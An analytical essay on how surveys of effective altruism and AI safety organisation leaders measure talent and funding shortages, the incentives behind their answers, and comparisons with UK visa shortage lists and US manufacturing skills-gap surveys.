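Forced choices make respondents give something up. In 2018 80,000 Hours asked leaders to rank the three main bottlenecks in drawing people into the movement, and gave three points for first place, two for second and one for third. This scoring counts a first place as three times a third place, which may not be what the leaders felt. In 2023 the organisers asked respondents to try to give no more than four groups the answer "Much more", which adds a mild forced choice to a rating scale.

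The question format can change which skill ranks first, even if respondents' opinions stay the same. In this invented example, ten leaders rate three skills from 1 to 7. They tick every skill they would rate 6 or higher on a tick-list, and name their favourite in a forced choice.

| | Four leaders' rating | Three leaders' rating | Other three leaders' rating | Average rating | Ticks | First choices |
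|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 | **4** |
| Operations | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4.8 | **7** | 3 |
| Communications | 5 | 6 | 7 | **5.9** | 6 | 3 |

Communications has the best average rating, operations the most ticks, and machine learning the most first choices. An organiser who wants to know whom each employer would hire next should use the forced choice. The tick-list suits a training programme that wants to serve as many employers as possible. The average rating is the hardest to interpret, because one leader may give a 5 where another would give a 7 for the same need.

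Rethink Priorities also asked leaders for ratios in 2024, and the answers may depend on what people feel comfortable saying. It asked how valuable a recruit from various groups would be over a career, compared with a typical attendee of a large EA conference. The median answer was no higher than 3 times for any group. It also asked how valuable outreach to various groups would be, compared with outreach at top universities, and there the median answers went up to 7.5 times. Rethink Priorities thought the likelier explanation was that the two lists contained different groups, but it also thought it possible that leaders are more willing to state large differences between kinds of outreach than between kinds of people.

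### Asking about real posts

Short job descriptions would fix many of the problems with categories. Instead of asking about "operations", a survey organiser could ask about a person who runs finance, hiring and legal compliance for an organisation of 30, and about another who plans and runs a three-month fellowship. The first could come from almost any charity or company, while the second may need to know the field. For each description, the leader would state how many such people the organisation expects to hire in the next two years, since a tick doesn't show whether it wants one person or fifty.

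The organiser could help to separate the meanings of "talent constrained" by asking about the last three posts the employer tried to fill: how many people applied, how many could have done the job, how long the post stayed open, and whether anyone turned down an offer and why. If five people applied and the employer hired none, that suggests too few people apply. If 300 applied and none was good enough, that suggests a high bar. If 20 of the 300 could have done the job and the employer hired one, it is not short of applicants, though it may be short of managers or money. Two refusals over salary suggest that the pay is too low.

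Describing past vacancies takes longer than ticking boxes, and leaders already found 30 minutes too short in 2024. In a small field, a detailed description can also identify the employer, so the organiser would have to publish only totals. Questions about the past miss unadvertised posts, organisations not yet founded, and future needs. 80,000 Hours noted that organisations tend to think about the next year or so, while somebody choosing what to study should look 5 to 20 years ahead. Records of past vacancies can't show what will be needed that far ahead, and leaders probably can't guess it either. According to the same article, some posts went between 2017 and 2019 from being hard to fill to having so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart.

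## What respondents and sponsors stand to gain

An employer that knows exactly which posts it cannot fill may still have a reason to overstate or understate the shortage. Donors and job seekers read these surveys, so an employer's answers can bring it money or applicants. Most of the organisers also have an interest in the results, because they depend on donors and on people who want to enter the field.

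Suppose the director of a training fellowship reports that AI safety badly needs more junior researchers. She would be answering strategically if she knew that employers were turning her graduates away but reported a shortage anyway because funders will read the results. Or she may believe there is a shortage because she mostly hears from graduates who found jobs. That belief is self-serving because it favours her, but she isn't trying to mislead anyone. Or her answer may be accurate, and the survey's organiser, who also runs a fellowship, may have asked only about junior researchers.

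A promise of anonymity might discourage respondents from answering strategically, but it would not change what they sincerely believe. A respondent whose sincere estimate is too high would still give that estimate if an outside analyst rewrote the questions.

### Which answer would pay

The table shows which answers would benefit each kind of respondent, whether or not anybody gives them.

| Respondent | Answer that would pay | Why | What it might cost |
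|---|---|---|---|
| Employer seeking donations | Money is short, and we could use a lot more | Donors look for places where money is needed | Applicants may worry about job security |
| Employer seeking staff | People are short, and our hires are very valuable | Careers advisers send candidates, and candidates feel needed | Donors may give elsewhere |
| Field-building organisation | The field lacks the people we train or recruit | Funders see a reason to pay for training, and students a reason to apply | Little, unless employers reject its graduates |
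| Funder | People are short, and other donors should give more | Its grantees get better applicants, and it pays a smaller share of their budgets | More organisations ask it to fund training |

Most non-profit employers want both donations and applicants, so their interests conflict. Open Philanthropy had a reason to want other donors to give in 2017. 80,000 Hours reported that the funder had begun to cover up to half the budgets of some organisations that support the movement, but generally no more, so the rest had to come from others. Open Philanthropy's staff answered the leader surveys of 2017 and 2018, and two major donors also took part in 2017.

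### Do leaders claim shortages to raise money?

Ordinary employers that want donations have an incentive to say they lack money rather than staff. This counts against the suspicion that their leaders report staff shortages to attract funds.

The 2018 respondents rated, from 0 to 4, how far a lack of talent and a lack of funding each held their organisations back. Because the ratings were separate, an employer could have claimed a severe shortage of both. 80,000 Hours reports averages of 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding, and at least about a tenth of respondents gave funding a 0. Many said that neither held them back much, which 80,000 Hours took to mean that they were already the right size or lacked something else, such as management capacity. The 2017 averages were similar, at 2.6 and 1.1.

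The leaders' answers were a poor way to raise money for their own organisations, even though those organisations needed donors. In 2017, 80,000 Hours warned that they might run short of funds within five years unless they found new donors. Yet in 2018 it told readers that a donor might do more good by giving to an organisation that was shorter of money. Its 2019 recap added that putting a high value on hires could discourage donations, because it implies that donations achieve little by comparison.

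The charge is more plausible for field-building organisations, since a shortage of people is a reason to fund those who recruit and train them. Seven of the 37 respondents in 2018 worked on movement building. If 35 people answered both rating questions, and all seven movement builders gave 4 for talent and 0 for funding, the other 28 would have averaged 2.5 for talent and 1.9 for funding. Even this extreme assumption only halves the gap between the two ratings, so the movement builders cannot have created it alone.

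Employers may also have hoped the survey would bring them applicants. The organiser was a careers adviser, and in 2017 it asked how it or CEA could help respondents get "the talent or funding you need". By a rough count of the 16 published answers, 11 asked for people or for help in finding them, and one asked for introductions to donors. One organisation had looked for a marketing expert but could not afford anyone good enough, so it hoped to find someone in the movement who cared about the work for its own sake. That employer was short of money, but telling a careers adviser that it was short of talent might help it find an expert willing to work for less.

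The ratings are therefore good evidence against the claim that employers exaggerated shortages to attract donations to themselves. They can't rule out exaggeration aimed at applicants, which would produce the same high talent ratings and low funding ratings. The prices leaders put on their hires are an even weaker test. A high price may impress donors who take it as a sign of excellent staff, or put off donors who conclude that the organisation has plenty of money. Leaders who can raise money easily may also name a higher price without trying to influence anybody.

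### What to tell a new funder

The incentive was clearer in 2024, when Rethink Priorities, at CEA's request, asked leaders how much more money their organisations could use well. It worded the question as an enquiry from a new, very large funder who wanted an estimate for a one-year grant: "What would you tell them?" The answers totalled $86.25 million, with a median of $5 million.

A leader who took those words literally would answer with what they would say in a negotiation, which may differ from what the organisation could use. For example, a director who could use $5 million well would ask for $8.3 million if they expected funders to cut every request by 40 per cent. If everyone had done this, the $86 million would represent real needs of about $52 million. The setting may also have brought negotiations to mind, since some of the guests worked in fundraising.

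The padding may not have been large, however. The funder was imaginary, and the half-hour limit left little time for scheming. Rethink Priorities also published no organisation's answer separately, so no single organisation could gain much. It sent the same question to organisations outside the forum, and the five that answered asked for much less, with a median of $1 million. Rethink Priorities thought this was probably because they were smaller. Publishing requests as a share of current budgets would have made them easier to compare, because $5 million is five times the budget of an organisation that spends $1 million but only a quarter of the budget of one that spends $20 million. A later survey could also ask what the organisation did the last time it received an unexpectedly large grant.

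The 2018 question about how much Open Philanthropy should pay for a new AI safety researcher, for example, had a similar weakness. Open Philanthropy funded some of the respondents' organisations. Respondents whose work was to find such people had an interest in giving a high answer, and no respondent would have had to pay, except perhaps Open Philanthropy's own staff.

### When a question rewards the truth

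In 2007 the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves analysed when a survey respondent does best by telling the truth. In their analysis, respondents who think their answer could affect something they care about will choose the answer that leads to the outcome they want, whether or not it is true. Otherwise, every answer is equally good for them, so they have no particular reason to lie or to think hard.

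A single yes-or-no vote on a proposal rewards truthful answers if everyone must help pay for the proposal when it passes. Suppose 20 employers vote on whether to hire a shared recruiter, at a cost of $20,000 each. An employer that thinks the recruiter would be worth $50,000 to it should vote yes, and one that thinks the value is $10,000 should vote no. Neither can gain by voting the other way. But if a donor would pay for the recruiter and asked each employer how much it would be worth to them, every employer that wanted the recruiter at all would have a reason to name a high figure.

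The leader surveys mostly resemble the donor's question. Respondents name any sum they like or tick up to six needs, without having to pay anything, and it is unclear who will act on the result. They gain nothing by answering honestly, but usually little by answering dishonestly either. Raising one rating from 2 to 4 among 35 answers moves the average by 0.06, and all the employers share any extra attention this attracts. Open questions about money give one person more influence. Among 27 answers, one respondent who writes $10 million instead of an honest $1 million raises the mean by $333,000.

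A funder could give respondents a real choice by offering each of them either a grant of $150,000 or a researcher whose salary it would pay for a year, then carrying out one respondent's choice, drawn at random. Because any choice might be carried out, respondents would do best to pick what they actually prefer. Varying the size of the grant between respondents would show roughly how much a researcher is worth to them. This would cost the funder about as much as one hire. It would not work for the scarcest senior people, because no funder could supply them.

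### Sincere overrating

A few strategic answers may barely change an average, but a belief that nearly all employers share shifts it. In its recap, 80,000 Hours said leaders may have valued their hires so highly because they were too optimistic about the people they had chosen, or because they wanted their own work to look valuable.

The 2018 survey offers weak evidence that leaders may overrate their own hires. The median price of losing one of the respondent's own senior hires for three years was $3 million, while the median for permanently adding an AI safety researcher to the community was $2.5 million. 80,000 Hours had expected the prices for new people to be higher, since that question covered their whole careers. However, the two questions specified different payers, and different groups answered them. Many of the senior hires were also directors or chief executives, who are likely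 to be worth more than a researcher. To test for overrating, a survey organiser could ask leaders to value a typical hire at their own organisation and one at a similar organisation they know well.

Answers about causes suggest that people's interests don't dictate what they say. Staff of animal charities leaned towards their own cause in 2018, but one of the five people from poverty charities named the fund for global development as the least effective of the four. The organiser of the 2017 survey said in the Forum comments that people who specialised in one cause, and so had the most obvious reason to promote it, were more inclined than others to say they had no view on which fund was best. Participants from GiveWell gave 80,000 Hours one vote but no figures, because they felt their opinions weren't clear enough.

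### The organisers' own positions

80,000 Hours ran the surveys, answered them and advised people who read the results. Three of its employees were among the respondents in both 2017 and 2018. They could not have changed the results much, since even if all three ticked operations as a need of their own organisation, 17 of the other 34 respondents did too. In its article on the 2018 results, 80,000 Hours twice invited readers who wanted to work at one of the surveyed organisations to ask for individual advice, and linked to a job board.

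An organiser can influence the results much more by choosing the questions and respondents. In a comment on the announcement of the 2017 results, a participant objected that the rule for choosing organisations was reasonable but happened to suit 80,000 Hours, which strongly favoured work on the long-term future and on building the movement. The organiser defended the rule as a natural way to group organisations, but said he would try to get more answers from people at charities that do direct work. The survey of staff at animal and poverty charities followed in 2018, and its results were partly unfavourable to the causes 80,000 Hours preferred. Publishing them counts in favour of 80,000 Hours, as does its later advice not to rely on its own figures.

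MATS runs fellowships, and it concludes in its 2025 study that fellowships play a "crucial role" in hiring. They let an employer or a trusted colleague watch a candidate work for months, which matters when supervisors are too scarce to risk a bad hire. In the acknowledgements, MATS thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for donations it needs to run its upcoming programmes. It ends the study by saying that it is accepting donations. MATS interviewed both funders and employers for the study but does not name them.

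The argument for fellowships is plausible, but the same interviews would also support other conclusions. Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. MATS also reported findings that were awkward for it: employers often found three months too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently, labs filled many jobs from within, and organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. These findings deserve more trust than the praise of fellowships, because MATS had less to gain from reporting them.

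BlueDot Impact reported that employers mainly lacked people with a strong track record who could lead work on their own. It then named unfamiliarity with the field as the biggest barrier for capable people and recommended its own free, 30-hour course as a first step. The course may well help an experienced engineer who knows nothing about AI safety, but it can't provide a track record, so people without one would need to build it elsewhere.

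### Anonymity and an outside analyst

Most respondents in 2017 and 2018 asked 80,000 Hours to anonymise their answers before sharing them with anyone else. This protects leaders who want to admit that money is plentiful or that a recent hire was disappointing. It also prevents respondents from using their answers to advertise their own organisations. But 80,000 Hours could apparently still see who had said what, and an employer that relies on it for candidates may hesitate to tell it that the candidates are poor. Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking whether the employers that reported the worst shortages went on to hire.

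In 2024 the analysis was done by Rethink Priorities, which did not run the forum. It acknowledged in its write-up that some respondents had found some questions too difficult. But Rethink Priorities did not choose the subjects. CEA asked for several of the questions, including the one about the new funder, and wanted others to stay the same as in earlier years. Staff at CEA and 80,000 Hours helped to design and run the survey and commented on the report. David Moss, one of the report's authors, described the role as designing questions to elicit the judgements that clients ask for, not deciding which judgements those should be.

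The independence had other limits. Rethink Priorities belongs to the same movement and also recruits staff. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports work to build the movement, recommended a grant for the project and warned in advance that readers might defer too much to the results. An outside analyst can report answers fairly, but it would need to write some of the questions without the sponsor's approval to reduce the sponsor's influence on them.

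### Shortages that win visas

In some labour markets, employers gain a definite benefit if they can establish a shortage, and others have had to judge how far to believe them. In Britain, for example, a panel of economists and migration experts advised the government on which occupations to put on an official shortage list, as the Migration Advisory Committee's *Assessing labour market shortages* (2017) explains. Employers recruiting for a listed job did not first have to show that no resident worker was available, and their recruits had priority when visas ran short. Personnel Today reported that, by the time the committee recommended scrapping or heavily reforming the list, employers could also pay sponsored workers in these jobs less than the usual minimum.

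The committee valued employers' surveys but noted that they show only what employers choose to report. It therefore started with 12 indicators, only three of which came from employers' accounts of their vacancies. The others tracked measures such as pay, hours, employment and how long vacancies stayed open. If workers are scarce, for instance, their pay should rise. But pay can also rise because workers have become more productive, so no single indicator is decisive. The committee took the statistics as a sign of a shortage only if a majority of the indicators suggested one, and it then weighed them against evidence from employers and others.

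Under a stricter scheme, employers' claims were not enough to get an occupation listed as in shortage, because it also needed a plan for training and recruiting more workers in Britain. The Migration Advisory Committee's *Temporary Shortage List* (2026) considered 82 occupations that need less than a degree. Businesses and their representatives sent 31 submissions through the committee's website, making 167 separate cases for listing an occupation. Government departments, which prepared the plans with help from employers, submitted them for 46 of the 82 occupations. The other 36 accounted for only about a fifth of the visas, so the requirement mostly removed occupations for which recruiting abroad mattered less.

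The Migration Advisory Committee's *Letter to the Home Secretary on the Temporary Shortage List* (2026) recommended 28 of the 46 for 18 months and none for the full three years. The committee rejected only seven because they were not in shortage, and another seven because their plans were particularly weak. It called the evidence of shortage generally weak and gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt, so the remaining claims were not necessarily sound.

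Nothing comparable depends on a leader survey in AI safety, so the temptation to exaggerate is smaller. But employers don't have to support their claims either. A fellowship could ask employers that report a shortage of research managers to promise interviews to three of its graduates. Employers with a real need would lose little by agreeing, while the others would have to spend time interviewing candidates they didn't want.

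### The American skills gap

American manufacturers have an interest in public spending on training whether or not they are short of workers. The National Association of Manufacturers, which lobbies for the industry, and the consultancy Deloitte surveyed them in 2011. Weaver and Osterman (2013) report in *Skill Demands and Mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing* that 67 per cent of respondents said they had a moderate to severe shortage of qualified workers, and 74 per cent said a lack of skilled production workers had significantly harmed their company's ability to expand or become more productive. Yet the industry had lost a third of its jobs in the previous decade, and skilled production workers' wages had not risen.

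Weaver and Osterman ran their own survey, which focused on what had happened when employers tried to hire. According to Assembly Magazine, they contacted a random sample of 2,700 manufacturing sites with at least ten employees in late 2012 and early 2013, and about 900 took part. They asked how many of the jobs most central to production were vacant, and how many had been vacant for at least three months.

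| Result | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| No vacancies | 65% |
| No vacancies of three months or more | 76% |
| Had at some time cut production because they could not fill a job | 15% |
| Called lack of access to skilled workers a major obstacle to financial success | 16% |

These figures come from the Economic Policy Institute's *Why Claims of Skills Shortages in Manufacturing Are Overblown*, in which Osterman and Weaver say that every employer has an interest in calling for more investment in the workforce. The typical site took four weeks to find someone and make an offer. In a University of Illinois article, Weaver estimated that no more than 16 to 25 per cent of sites might have vacancies because of a skills gap. Peter Cappelli's 2015 review of the wider American debate also found little support for employers' complaints.

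The surveys behind the 74 and 16 per cent figures were a year or more apart and asked different questions, so the difference between them does not measure exaggeration. A shortage can harm productivity significantly without being a major obstacle to financial success. Weaver and Osterman's respondents, typically plant managers, stood to gain from public training just as the industry survey's respondents did, yet most reported no problem. A lobby's survey may invite complaints that an academic one does not, and the two may also have reached different firms.

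The count of long-term vacancies is the most useful part for AI safety. An employer can easily exaggerate by calling a shortage severe, but would have to invent a fact to claim that a filled job has been vacant for three months. The count is less reliable in a small field, where an organisation may not advertise a job until it has somebody in mind.

### Looking for strategic answers directly

No organiser of the AI safety surveys, or of the earlier surveys of EA organisations, has published direct evidence that anyone answered strategically. There are only opinions about what might have happened, such as 80,000 Hours' mention of self-promotion. In the comments on the 2024 results, Moss of Rethink Priorities guessed that if the values were misleading, the reason was more likely something like social desirability than confusion. Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that others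 will approve of, which need not involve any plan to influence funders. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because none of the organisers reports having looked for it.

A survey organiser could test whether respondents answer strategically by telling a random half that the results are mainly for funders and the other half that they are mainly for job seekers. Both descriptions would have to be true, which the organiser could ensure by preparing a separate summary for each audience. If the first group reported a greater shortage of money and the second a greater shortage of people, that would be fairly direct evidence of strategic answers. If the groups gave similar answers, either the respondents were honest or they assumed that both audiences would see all the results.

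One round of the experiment would detect only a large effect. The 2018 funding ratings suggest a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With that spread and 18 people in each group, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 1.1 points on the 0-to-4 scale, which is nearly as large as the gap between the talent and funding ratings that year. Repeating the experiment at several forums, or asking each person both questions a few months apart, could reveal a smaller effect.
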